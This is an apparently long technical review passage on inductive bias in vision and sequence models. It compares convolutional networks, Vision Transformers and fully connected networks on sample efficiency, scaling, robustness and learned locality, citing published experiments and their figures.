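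Changing the training target can reduce the number of examples needed by more than changing the architecture does. Korchinski and colleagues also trained transformers with data2vec, in which a network predicts its own internal representations of the masked tokens instead of the tokens themselves. Once a network has decoded one level, its targets contain the symbols of that level, so the path from a sequence to its target always has three rules. The number of examples needed grew as about v·m³, whatever the depth of the hierarchy. With v = 16, m = 4 and L = 4, v·m³ is 1,024, compared with 16,384 for v·m⁵ and 262,144 for v·m⁷. These numbers again leave out constants, which may differ between the methods.

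### Classification and variable trees

The comparison by Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues suits convolution unusually well. The kernels matched the tree exactly, both in width and in the boundaries between pairs, and the rules were the same everywhere within a level, as weight sharing assumes. Sentences are less regular, since a phrase can have two words or ten. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that trees of varying shape might favour attention because it is more flexible, and they propose this as a natural next test.

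*Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) introduces a version in which a symbol can become either two or three symbols. Strings from the same grammar then vary in length, and the boundaries between groups are no longer known in advance. The same tokens can also have more than one possible parent. In the toy grammar above, adding a rule that turns r into 121 would make it unclear whether the 12 at the start of a string came from p or was part of a longer group.

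They compared three networks on naming a string's top symbol. One was a convolutional network with overlapping kernels wide enough to cover both kinds of group. Another was a standard transformer. The third was a specialised network with separate filters for groups of two and three, so that its layers mirrored the possible trees. As the vocabulary and the number of rules increased, the number of examples needed grew at the same rate for all three. With three levels, the specialised network needed far fewer examples than the transformer, and the convolutional network came in between. Built-in structure therefore reduced the number of examples needed by a large constant factor but did not slow its growth.

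The task changed along with the trees, so this result does not show that variable trees remove convolution's advantage in scaling. When the target is the top symbol of a fixed tree, every group of tokens is L rules away from it, so a shared kernel cannot learn the rules at an easier position and then apply them elsewhere. Even on fixed trees, the architecture only mildly affects how many examples this task needs, as long as the network is deep enough. Parley and colleagues leave next-token prediction on variable trees for future work. Their trees also have the same depth on every branch, unlike those of real sentences.

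Weight sharing can still matter a great deal for classification when features vary in position. Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, scattered uninformative tokens among the informative ones, so that the same feature could appear in slightly different places. The number of examples a convolutional network needed grew only as (s₀ + 1)², where s₀ is the number of uninformative tokens per informative one. For locally connected networks, the factor by which the extra tokens increased the number of examples needed grew exponentially with the depth of the hierarchy.

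### From random grammars to text

The argument from correlations also makes a prediction about real text. Suppose that the uncertainty about the next token approaches its limit as n^(−γ) when the model can see n tokens of context, and that correlations between tokens n places apart fall as n^(−β). A correlation at distance n then becomes detectable after about n^(2β) training tokens, and the excess loss should fall as

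P^(−γ/(2β))

where P now counts tokens. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, measured γ and β on Wikipedia articles and on a collection of short stories written by language models. The slopes they predicted closely matched the learning curves of transformers trained on the same text, especially with longer contexts.

In the Random Hierarchy Model, γ/(2β) equals the slower transformer exponent, and the convolutional exponent would be γ/β. Yet the transformers trained on real text had feedforward layers and predicted a token at every position, the two features that might explain the faster scaling in Korchinski and colleagues' experiment. The irregular structure of text may be one reason the two results differ. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues did not train convolutional networks, so their results don't show whether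 convolution would have a steeper learning curve on text.

A fixed tree seems to describe short stretches of text well. In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) trained models that combine neighbouring tokens in a tree of fixed shape and learn the hidden features from data. On the short stories, these models predicted the next token about as well as the best reference models with contexts of up to about eight tokens. With longer contexts, they fell behind deep transformers with the same number of parameters, though Das and colleagues caution that better training methods might narrow the gap. Their models also used different weights to combine tokens at different positions, so they lacked the weight sharing that gave convolutional networks the better exponent on the artificial grammar.

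## Convolutional networks and Vision Transformers as image data grows

Because photographs have no known grammar, researchers cannot calculate how many a network should need. They measure this by training convolutional networks and transformers on increasingly large collections of images. In the 2020 experiments that introduced the Vision Transformer, it did worse than convolutional networks when trained on small collections but better when trained on large ones. Later work attributed much of the difference to training methods and to the use of older convolutional networks in the comparison.

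### The original experiments

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained Vision Transformers on three collections of labelled images: ImageNet (1.3 million images), ImageNet-21k (14 million) and JFT, a private Google collection (303 million). They then fine-tuned the networks, or trained them a little further, on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They compared them with ResNets, a convolutional design from 2015, updated with newer normalisation layers.

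When trained only on ImageNet, ResNets outperformed Vision Transformers, and making the transformer larger did not help. ViT-B/16, with 86 million weights and 16-pixel patches, scored 77.9%, while ViT-L/16, with 307 million weights, scored 76.5%. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised ViT-L/16 to 85.3%. Pretraining on JFT raised it to 87.8%, just above the largest ResNet's 87.5%, and the larger ViT-H/14 reached 88.6%.

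To find how much data changed the ranking, Dosovitskiy and colleagues also pretrained networks on random subsets of JFT with 9, 30 and 90 million images. They then froze each network and fitted a linear classifier to its outputs, using a small number of labelled ImageNet images. ViT-B/32, which runs slightly faster than ResNet50, did much worse than ResNet50 after pretraining on 9 million images but better after 90 million or more. A larger pair of networks followed the same pattern, and the ResNets levelled off sooner than the Vision Transformers. This reversal is what we should see if built-in structure eventually hurts performance.

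On the full JFT collection, the transformers needed a quarter to half as much compute as the ResNets to reach the same accuracy, averaged over five test datasets. The gap between the best models looks much larger, with 680 core-days of pretraining on Google's TPU chips for ViT-L/16 and 9,900 for the largest ResNet. Dosovitskiy and colleagues caution that differences in training schedule and optimiser could account for part of such a gap.

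Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried hybrids, in which the transformer receives feature maps from a ResNet instead of raw patches. The hybrids were slightly better than plain transformers at small compute budgets, but the difference vanished in larger models. This surprised them, because they thought local processing might help at any size. The result is some of their best evidence that convolution stops helping as models grow, because it doesn't depend on how good a pure ResNet is.

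### How much the training recipe explains

The subset experiment used the same settings for every network and no extra regularisation (methods that discourage a network from memorising its training examples). The aim was to compare the architectures alone, but leaving out regularisation probably favoured the ResNets on small subsets. A transformer has fewer built-in restrictions to limit memorisation, so its performance suffers more from the lack of regularisation.

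Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, trained the ViT-B architecture on ImageNet alone and reached 83.1% accuracy. The original had scored 77.9% at the same image resolution. Much of the improvement came from data augmentation, which varies the training images. For example, Mixup blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another. At a lower resolution, dropping both reduced accuracy from 81.8% to 75.8%.

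Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *How to train your ViT?*, found that augmentation, regularisation and extra compute could together help as much as having about ten times as much training data. Their transformers trained on ImageNet-21k matched or beat counterparts trained on JFT. In the original 2020 experiment, transformers overtook convolutional networks between 9 and 90 million images, also a factor of ten. The crossing point therefore depends heavily on the training recipe, and the 2020 figure is a poor guide to how much data a transformer needs.

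Augmentation is also a way to build in knowledge. Random cropping shows the network the same object in different positions with the same label, so the network learns from examples some of what weight sharing imposes. Someone still has to know that position rarely changes the label, which is the kind of human input Brooks wanted to count.

Convolutional networks also benefit from the newer training recipe. Touvron and colleagues used a similar recipe to train RegNetY-16GF, a convolutional network about as large as ViT-B, and it scored 82.9% against the transformer's 81.8%. With 1.3 million training images, convolution still had an advantage of about one percentage point.

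### Rebuilding a ResNet

In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of the training recipe from that of the architecture. They started with ResNet-50, which scored 76.1% with its original training. Their target was Swin-T, a transformer that needs a similar amount of computation and scored 81.3%. Swin transformers process an image in stages, like most convolutional networks, and restrict attention to small windows.

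The newer training recipe alone raised ResNet-50 to 78.8%, which closed about half of the gap. Liu and colleagues then changed the design step by step, borrowing features of transformers other than attention. Widening the kernels from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 and removing most of the nonlinear steps each added 0.7 points. Kernels of 9 by 9 and 11 by 11 brought no further gain. The finished network, ConvNeXt-T, scored 82.0%.

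Swin already has locality and stages, so we can learn little about the plain Vision Transformer (ViT) from ConvNeXt beating Swin. Liu and colleagues also built a version of ConvNeXt without stages, which, like a ViT, keeps the same grid of patches throughout. Together with their other results, this allows a comparison of four networks that are nearly equal in size and computation, all trained only on ImageNet.

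| | Same grid throughout | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| **Attention** | ViT-B: 81.8% | Swin-B: 83.5% |
| **Convolution** | ConvNeXt-B without stages: 82.0% | ConvNeXt-B: 83.8% |

Replacing attention with convolution changes accuracy by only 0.2 or 0.3 points, while adding stages changes it by 1.7 or 1.8. Some of the larger change may come from patch size, because the networks in the right-hand column also start from 4-pixel patches instead of 16-pixel ones. Even so, hierarchy looks like the more valuable assumption here.

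Transformers did not outperform convolutional networks when pretrained on the 14-million-image collection, although many researchers had expected them to do so with more pretraining data. At equal resolution, the convolutional ConvNeXt-B scored 86.8%, while the transformers Swin-B and ViT-B/16 scored 86.4% and 85.4%.

### Four billion images

In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) pretrained NFNets, a family of purely convolutional networks from 2021, on a version of JFT with about 4 billion labelled images. They compared the results with published figures for transformers pretrained on a 3-billion-image version, and estimated how much compute each would need on the same type of chip.

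| Network | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Pretraining cost (TPU-v4 core-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

Extra augmentation during fine-tuning raised the NFNet's accuracy to 90.4%. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that NFNets were designed for this chip and run less well on others, so the small difference in compute shouldn't be given much weight.

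As compute increased, the NFNets' loss on unseen JFT images fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes. The early levelling-off in the 2020 experiments therefore came from those ResNets or their training, not from convolution in general. Smith and colleagues complain that many studies of Vision Transformers compare them with weak convolutional networks, typically the original ResNet.

The NFNets show no sign that convolution lowers accuracy or wastes compute at this scale, so even if it stops helping once there is enough data, that alone is not a reason to drop it. Convolution does not cause a plateau, at least up to 4 billion images, contrary to Sutton's prediction that built-in structure eventually does. It isn't necessary either, since the transformers in the same table reached the same accuracy without it. These results leave the milder claim that the choice makes no difference with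 enough data.

Smith and colleagues nevertheless see their result as support for the bitter lesson, because compute and data mattered most for any "sensibly designed" model. They call a model sensibly designed if it is expressive enough and passes training signals stably through its layers. Gwern attached a similar condition to his prediction.

ImageNet accuracy may be too coarse to detect a remaining difference between the architectures. *Scaling MLPs* notes that some ImageNet pictures contain several objects but have only one label, so part of the last 10% of error is irreducible. The comparison also gives every network equal compute and access to billions of images, so it can't show which architecture would need fewer of them.

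### Networks with neither locality nor weight sharing

A Vision Transformer applies the same weights to every patch, so its success shows only that an image model can work without built-in locality between patches. *Scaling MLPs* tests fully connected networks, which have neither built-in locality nor weight sharing. The best one trained from scratch scored 75.4% on CIFAR-10 and 31.7% on ImageNet, even with data augmentation and 5,000 passes through the data. ResNet18, a small convolutional network, scored 93.2% and 69.7%.

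Pretraining on about 12 million images from ImageNet-21k raised the fully connected networks to 94.2% on CIFAR-10, slightly above ResNet18 trained from scratch. The paper concludes that scale can compensate for a lack of inductive bias. It can, but the networks were pretrained on about 240 times as many images as ResNet18 used, since ResNet18 was trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images.

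Augmentation mattered even more than it did for transformers. Without it, a network pretrained on the 12 million images scored 69.9% on CIFAR-10, less than a network trained with augmentation on CIFAR-10 alone.

On ImageNet, even the pretrained network reached 43.3%. One likely reason is that ImageNet's objects, unlike CIFAR-10's, are often off-centre. When the network averaged its predictions over 100 random crops of each test image, its ImageNet score rose by about 8 points and its CIFAR-10 score by little more than 1. So 12 million examples did not fully replace weight sharing. Working with images of 64 by 64 pixels probably also put the network at a disadvantage to ResNet18, which used images at their original size.

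The scaling exponents also suggest that these networks have too few training examples. Error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of weights but only as N^(−0.35) with the number of images N. To make the best use of ten times the compute, a fully connected network needs about 4.5 times as many images and 2.2 times as many weights, whereas the usual advice for transformers is to increase each by a factor of about 3.2.

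### What vision systems use in 2026

With plenty of data, convolutional networks and Vision Transformers reach similar accuracy, but many leading systems now use plain Vision Transformers. Isaac Robinson, research lead at the computer vision company Roboflow, gives two reasons in AI Engineer's *How Transformers Finally Ate Vision* (2026): researchers developed powerful pretraining methods for these models, and the boom in language models led to fast software for attention.

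One such method is the masked autoencoder, which hides many of an image's patches and trains the network to reconstruct them. It suits transformers because they can process only the remaining patches, while an ordinary convolution needs a complete grid. Hiera, a transformer from Meta, was made by removing vision-specific components one at a time from a model that had many of them. Masked pretraining made up for the missing structure, and the simpler model ran faster. This supports the claim that pretraining can supply a prior that the architecture lacks.

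Meta's Segment Anything models, which outline objects in pictures, illustrate the trend. The original used a plain ViT with masked pretraining, and SAM 2 used Hiera. Robinson describes SAM 3 as a return to relying on a massively pretrained network. MobileSAM, a smaller version for cheaper hardware, combined convolution and attention.

ConvNeXt V2, a fully convolutional network, uses masked pretraining. AI Engineer points to it in a write-up of Robinson's talk to correct Robinson's claim that masked pretraining can't work with convolution. DINOv3, a prominent family of pretrained vision models, also includes ConvNeXt versions. So the transformer's popularity owes a good deal to where researchers have put their effort. Smith and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both acknowledge that it also has a practical advantage, because similar components can process text, images and other kinds of data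 in one system.

Convolution keeps an advantage on large images. Doubling an image's height and width quadruples a convolutional network's computation, but it multiplies the number of patch pairs that attention compares by 16. Faster software makes attention practical at ordinary image sizes, but the computation still grows just as fast with image size.

### Small datasets

With enough augmentation, a transformer can come close to a convolutional network when both are trained on only tens of thousands of labelled images. Touvron and colleagues trained both kinds from scratch on CIFAR-10, for up to 7,200 passes through its 50,000 training images. The convolutional network, RegNetY, reached 98.0% accuracy, and the transformer reached 97.5%.

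Robots often have to learn from far less data. In *X-Distill*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first trained two small networks, a ResNet-18 and a cut-down ViT with 11 million weights each, to reproduce the outputs of DINOv2, a large pretrained ViT, on ImageNet photographs. They then trained each network on ten demonstrations of each simulated robot task. Across 29 tasks, the ResNet-18 succeeded 90.7% of the time and the small ViT 57.2%. Some of this gap may come from the first stage, since the small ViT may have learned less from DINOv2 than the ResNet-18 did.

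On a real robot arm, with 20 to 25 demonstrations per task, the same ResNet-18, which had learned from a heavily pretrained transformer, succeeded in 75.6% of trials. A ResNet-18 trained only on the demonstrations succeeded in 41.9%, and a DINOv2 transformer fine-tuned on them succeeded in 31.4%. Convolution's built-in structure was therefore still useful with pretraining here, and the two worked best together.

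Convolutional networks at best matched transformers on a geometric task in *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (Kaya, Bilik and Stainvas, 2025). The study fine-tuned pretrained networks to estimate how two camera views of the same scene relate geometrically. With 32 pairs of images from a driving dataset, a convolutional network had the lowest error, but its lead over the best transformer wasn't statistically significant. In the large-data setting, the best transformer had an error of 0.14, compared with 0.24 for the best convolutional network.

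Model size may explain part of the change, because a small network has less capacity to memorise 32 examples, whatever its architecture. With little data, the winning convolutional network also beat a larger version of itself, and a transformer did better when Kaya and colleagues froze its lower layers, which left fewer weights to train.

Labelled scans are scarce in medicine because experts have to annotate them. Kaya and colleagues cite a 2024 study of heart images by Granizo and colleagues as evidence that convolutional networks are better than transformers at segmentation, the task of outlining structures, when both are trained from scratch on smaller datasets. This does not show whether a transformer pretrained on other scans would catch up.

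### Images unlike the training data

Two networks with the same ImageNet score can differ in accuracy on other kinds of images. Researchers test this with collections such as ImageNet-C (pictures with added noise, blur or artificial weather), ImageNet-R (paintings, embroidery and other renditions), ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) and ImageNet-A (ordinary photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong).

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, found that whether transformers or ResNets were more robust depended on pretraining, much as it does for ordinary accuracy. When pretrained on 1.3 million images, transformers were less robust than ResNets of similar size on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, and making them larger didn't help. With ImageNet-21k, most transformers were more robust than the ResNets, and with JFT their lead was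 clearer and grew with model size. On ImageNet-A they led only with JFT, and even that lead is suspect because the images were chosen because a ResNet misclassified them.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also searched for the shift of up to 16 pixels and rotation of up to 30 degrees that would most harm each network's performance. Transformers with 16-pixel patches performed about as well as the ResNets, even though weight sharing might be expected to protect the ResNets from shifts. Transformers with 32-pixel patches did much worse, so patch size mattered more than whether a network used convolution.

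These ResNets were the older baselines used in the original Vision Transformer experiments. Liu and colleagues report the accuracy of newer networks on three of the collections.

| Network | Pretraining images | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 0.0% | 36.1% | 24.1% |
| Swin-B | 1.3 million | 35.8% | 46.6% | 32.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 1.3 million | 36.7% | 51.3% | 38.2% |
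| ConvNeXt-B | 14 million | 62.3% | 64.9% | 51.6% |

With the same pretraining data, the modern convolutional network scores 1 to 6 points higher than the transformer. Pretraining on the larger collection adds 13 to 26 points, although higher-resolution images also raise the scores in the last row. The amount of pretraining data appears to matter much more than the choice between convolution and attention.

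*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) found that transformers did substantially better than convolutional networks on unfamiliar images, even when both were trained in the same way and without large-scale pretraining. The two were equally good at resisting adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause mistakes. The paper attributed the transformers' advantage to self-attention, but results from ConvNeXt, which came out shortly afterwards, show that a network can be at least as robust without any attention.

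Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) included ConvNeXt in their comparison, *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, and found "no clear winner". One test put objects in front of backgrounds taken from pictures of other classes. Compared with backgrounds from the right class, this lowered accuracy by about 3 to 3.5 points for ConvNeXt networks and 4 to 4.5 for the transformers. Another test gave objects the texture of a different class, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The larger ViT was easily the best at recognising the shape, with 47% correct, while Swin transformers did worse than ConvNeXt networks of similar size.

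Pinto and colleagues also joined handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles, so that either half of the picture was enough to predict the label. Nearly all the networks, including transformers, learned the digit and ignored the vehicle, even though transformers can attend to the whole image. When the digits in the test images were random, accuracy dropped to about 50%, no better than guessing.

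*Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) found more specific differences by using computer-generated images to change one factor at a time. ConvNeXt handled unusual poses and object sizes better than Swin, while Swin handled partly hidden objects better. Larger networks and more training data made both more robust.

A network can also lose the robustness it gained from large-scale pretraining when it is fine-tuned for a new task, as the title of *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) indicates. In that paper, a ViT pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of about 2 billion web images, started out as the most robust of several versions of the same network.

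## Whether generic networks learn locality on their own

A Vision Transformer that is as accurate as a convolutional network may have learned locality from its training images, or it may recognise objects in some other way. Researchers have looked for locality inside trained networks, and they have also removed built-in structure piece by piece to see which parts networks learn from data.

### Inside a trained Vision Transformer

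A ViT's position vectors start out random. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that, after training, patches close together in the image had similar position vectors, as did patches in the same row or column. The network had learned how the patches were arranged in a grid, which probably explains why position encodings designed for two dimensions brought no improvement.

They also measured how far each attention head looks. A head's attention distance is

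(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ

where n is the number of patches, aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that patch i gives to patch j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. On a 14-by-14 grid, a head that attends evenly to the 3-by-3 block around each patch scores about 1.1 patches, and a head that attends evenly to the whole image scores about 7.3. In the lowest layers of the trained ViT, some heads had consistently short distances while others already covered most of the image. Distances grew with depth. The short-range heads were less pronounced in hybrids that run a ResNet first, so they may do the work of early convolutions.

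*ConViT* also tracked attention distance during training on ImageNet. The distance fell in every layer during the first few passes through the data, then stayed low in the lower layers and gradually rose in the upper ones.

The recovered grid adds little accuracy. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) trained a ViT on ImageNet without position vectors, so it had no information about how the patches were arranged. It scored 81.2%, against 82.8% with learned position vectors. The arrangement of pixels within each patch, which the design supplies, matters much more. When they swapped the same 25,000 pairs of pixels in every image before cutting it into patches, nearly every pixel moved and accuracy fell to 57.6%.

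### A theorem about learned groups

Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022), in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, prove that gradient descent can learn which patches belong together. In their artificial task, each image has D patches, divided into fixed groups of C that the network has to discover. Every patch in one randomly chosen group contains the same feature, multiplied by the image's label of +1 or −1. Each patch outside that group has a small probability q of containing the feature with a random sign. All patches also contain noise.

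With 196 patches, groups of four and q = 10%, an image contains about 19 stray features alongside the four real ones. A network that adds up all the features mislabels about 18% of images, while one that counts only groups whose four patches all agree mislabels fewer than one in 1,000.

The proof covers a simple transformer with one layer and one head. Its attention scores depend only on position, and training adjusts them directly, along with one vector that detects the feature. Each position averages the detector's responses, weighted by its attention. A polynomial of degree three or more then amplifies large averages, and the network adds up the results. An average is large when the patches contributing to it agree, so training strengthens attention within a group faster than attention between groups. After training on enough examples (a number that grows as some power of the patch dimension),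 each position's C highest attention scores are for its own group, and the network labels nearly all new images correctly.

The patches in a group don't have to be neighbours. To test this on real images, Jelassi and colleagues cut CIFAR-100 pictures into small blocks and rearranged the blocks in the same way in every picture. Two convolutional networks did badly when the blocks were small, but the ViT was unaffected. Its position vectors looked disordered, but reversing the rearrangement revealed the usual local pattern, so the ViT had learned from the images alone which patches were originally adjacent.

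A ViT does not always learn locality. In another experiment, every patch was independent random noise, and a small convolutional network generated the labels. A one-layer ViT learned to predict the labels well, but its position vectors did not reflect the convolution's neighbourhoods. A local rule for the labels was therefore not enough to produce locality when the patches were unrelated.

A small ViT restricted to attention that ignores image content scored 68.9% on ImageNet, only 3 points below the 71.9% achieved with ordinary attention. Attention's contribution to that ViT's accuracy therefore comes mostly from a pattern that stays the same from image to image, like a convolution's weights.

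### Transformers on single pixels

Patches are a form of built-in locality. Nguyen and colleagues removed it by giving a transformer each pixel as a separate input, with position vectors learned from scratch. On CIFAR-100, a small transformer scored 86.4% with single pixels and 83.7% with patches of 2 by 2. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, single pixels scored 0.4 to 1.3 points higher at three model sizes. Shrinking a picture normally blends neighbouring pixels, which could reintroduce some locality, so they also tried shrinking pictures by copying single pixels from the original. The pixel transformer then scored 75.6% and the patch transformer 70.5%.

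Heads in the pixel transformer's early layers concentrated on small groups of pixels, but in the first layer, unlike in a convolution, those groups were often far from the attending pixel. Attention maps for the central pixel already picked out the foreground object within the first four layers, perhaps because pixels of one object tend to have similar colours.

These comparisons give both transformers the same image, but the pixel transformer computes 16 times as many attention scores. For a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet picture, it would need about 2.5 billion attention scores per head, compared with 38,416 for 16-by-16-pixel patches. When Nguyen and colleagues fixed the sequence length instead, single pixels gave the worst results, because the picture had to shrink to 14 by 14 pixels.

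The pixel transformer also keeps weight sharing, since it processes every pixel with the same weights. Nguyen and colleagues think this is why it succeeds where the ViT with swapped pixels fails. After the swaps, each patch contains a different jumble of pixels, and no single set of weights suits all of them.

### Fully connected networks

A fully connected network has neither assumption, and ordinary training on photographs does not supply them. In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, Behnam Neyshabur changed the training method. The method, β-LASSO, repeats two steps for every weight w:

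w ← w − η(g + λ sign(w))

w ← 0 if |w| < βλ

Here g is the gradient of the error, η is the step size, λ sets a constant pull towards zero, and β sets the threshold below which the method removes a weight. The method tends to produce networks with few non-zero weights, but it does not favour weights on neighbouring pixels.

| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, ordinary training | 78.6% | 51.4% | 91.8% |
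| Fully connected, β-LASSO | 85.2% | 59.6% | 94.1% |
| Locally connected | 85.9% | 62.0% | 94.0% |
| Convolutional | 87.1% | 62.5% | 93.4% |

β-LASSO closed most of the gap, and the units in the first layer came to read small neighbourhoods. They often skipped adjacent pixels, which carry nearly the same information, and sampled a slightly wider area instead. Li and colleagues' lower bound for fully connected networks does not rule this out. It applies to training methods that treat every rotation of the pixel space alike, and a pull towards zero on individual weights breaks that symmetry.

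The method does not learn weight sharing. Neyshabur's analysis suggests that sharing helps generalisation only if the pattern of equal weights has a short description. Listing an arbitrary pattern can take about as many bits as sharing saves, so encouraging weights to be similar would not be enough to improve generalisation.

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, obtained something close to both properties with ordinary gradient descent, but on artificial images. They generated smooth random fields and passed each pixel through a function that flattens out at high and low values, which produces patches with sharp edges. A fully connected network with 100 hidden units distinguished images with fine patches from images with coarse ones with more than 98% accuracy.

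About half of the units came to read one small region each. With more units, these regions covered the whole image, and their weights resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task. Ingrosso and Goldt measured how concentrated a unit's weights were with

Σ wᵢ⁴ / (Σ wᵢ²)²

which is 1 if all the weight is on one pixel and 1/784 if it is spread evenly over a 28-by-28 image.

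A repeat of the experiment used blurry images with no sharp edges, in which each pair of pixels had the same correlation as in the original images. Accuracy was only slightly lower, but none of the units became local, and their weights formed waves across the whole image. When pairwise correlations are the only structure and are the same at every position, the learning equations drive the weights towards a few waves, and nothing confines a unit to a particular place. Edges create correlations among groups of four pixels, which add a term to the equations that concentrates a unit's weights in one region.

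Ingrosso and Goldt acknowledge that fully connected networks trained in the usual way to classify photographs do not develop convolutional structure, even though photographs also have edges.

### Networks that start local

If training has trouble finding locality, a designer can supply it at the start, as in *ConViT*. A gate then lets training discard it. Each head computes two sets of attention shares, one from content and one from relative position, and mixes them:

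(1 − g) × content share + g × position share

Each head has a learned gate g between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.73, so position counts for more than content at first. Adding the two scores before the softmax had worked less well, because the larger score dominated and content had little effect.

The comparison below is with DeiT, a ViT that uses Touvron and colleagues' training recipe. Both networks trained on fractions of ImageNet.

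| Share of ImageNet | DeiT | ConViT |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.8% | 47.8% |
| 10% | 48.0% | 59.6% |
| 30% | 66.1% | 73.7% |
| 50% | 74.6% | 78.2% |
| 100% | 79.9% | 81.4% |

ConViT's lead over DeiT in accuracy shrinks from 13 points to 1.5, but its saving in training images shrinks much less. ConViT with 5% of the data does about as well as DeiT with 10%, so DeiT needs about twice as many images. ConViT with 50% does about as well as DeiT would with 80%, judging by interpolation between DeiT's scores, so DeiT would still need about 1.6 times as many.

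ConViT was also larger in this comparison, with 27 million weights against 22 million. When both models were the same size and trained on 10% of the data, ConViT scored 59.7% and DeiT 47.8%. A version of ConViT that could attend by relative position, but had a fixed gate and was not initialized to attend locally, scored 54.6%. More than half of the gain therefore came from letting the heads use relative position.

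Training removed much of the locality. The average gate fell in every layer and reached roughly zero in layers 6 to 10, though some heads in the first five layers still used position. Attention distances were still shorter than DeiT's at the end of training, so the starting point had a lasting effect.

*IBiT* (Giri, 2025) multiplies the attention shares by a learned mask and rescales them. The mask initially favours nearby patches, and its values fall smoothly with distance. It also scales the training signal, so attention between nearby patches changes fastest. In the trained network, the early layers had strong local masks, but the later layers had lost much of theirs.

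IBiT scored 74.2% on ImageNet, compared with published scores of 72.2% for DeiT and 73.1% for ConViT at a similar size. But Giri had also removed the CutMix augmentation, arguing that it interferes with learning local structure. With CutMix restored, IBiT scored 72.2%, only 0.7 points above Giri's own run of DeiT. Since Giri does not report DeiT without CutMix, it is unclear how much of the two points IBiT gained without CutMix comes from the masks.

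### Learning from a convolutional teacher

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. *Grid-Preserving Knowledge Distillation* (Choi, Park and Cho, 2026) used it to pass convolutional structure to a standard ViT. The teacher was a small ResNet trained on the same images as the student, and the student learned to match the teacher's internal features position by position. The student needs the teacher only during training.

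On CIFAR-100, this raised the ViT's accuracy from 65.1% to 82.4%, although the teacher scored only 70.4%. When Choi and colleagues scrambled the positions of the teacher's features, using one fixed rearrangement throughout training, the student's accuracy fell to 68.4%. The features still contained the same information, so about four fifths of the gain depended on their original positions. Older methods that train the student to match only the teacher's class probabilities, or a single summary of its features, scored between 67.7% and 69.1%.

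Distillation let the ViT learn from far fewer examples. With 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, the distilled ViT scored 67.6%, more than the 64.7% that an undistilled one reached with all 50,000. But the undistilled baseline was weak. It scored 88.7% on CIFAR-10, where Touvron and colleagues' transformer reached 97.5% with much longer training, so better training might achieve part of the gain without a teacher.

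Studies disagree about how distillation from a convolutional teacher affects a ViT's attention distance. *ConViT* reports that it makes attention more local, whereas Choi and colleagues found that their method widened attention towards the level of a ViT pretrained on ImageNet. *ConViT* measured a ViT trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images with the distillation method of Touvron and colleagues, in which the student imitates the teacher's predictions. Choi and colleagues matched features instead and used 100,000 images, and their undistilled ViT already had very local or erratic attention in its early layers. Despite their wider attention, the distilled networks also gave more stable features when the image shifted, as convolutional networks do. A short attention distance is therefore not a reliable sign that a transformer has learned what a convolution builds in.

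### Locality in image generation

A diffusion model removes noise in stages. During training, it sees an image with noise of variance σ² added and has to estimate the original. The estimate with the smallest average error on a training set y₁ to y_N has an exact formula:

estimate = Σₘ cₘ yₘ, with cₘ proportional to exp(−‖x − yₘ‖² / 2σ²)

where x is the noisy image and the shares cₘ add up to one. When little noise remains, the closest training image has almost the entire share. A perfectly trained model would therefore only ever reproduce its training images, but real models produce new ones.

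Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attribute the difference to locality and translation equivariance. A local network estimates each pixel from the patch around it, so the formula compares only that patch with the training images. If the network is also equivariant, it can't use the patch's position, so the formula compares the patch with patches from everywhere in every training image. Neighbouring regions can then follow different training images, producing a mosaic of training patches that fit together locally.

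*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the argument to images with a fixed set of pixel values. There are about 10³⁰⁸ black-and-white images of 32 by 32 pixels but only 512 patches of 3 by 3, so a modest training set can contain nearly all of the patches but almost none of the images. As the patch grows to the size of the image, the formula goes back to memorising the training images.

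Kamb and Ganguli's formula closely predicts the output of trained convolutional models, with a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96 on four image collections (1 would be a perfect match). They get this match after adjusting the patch size at each stage of generation to fit the trained network.

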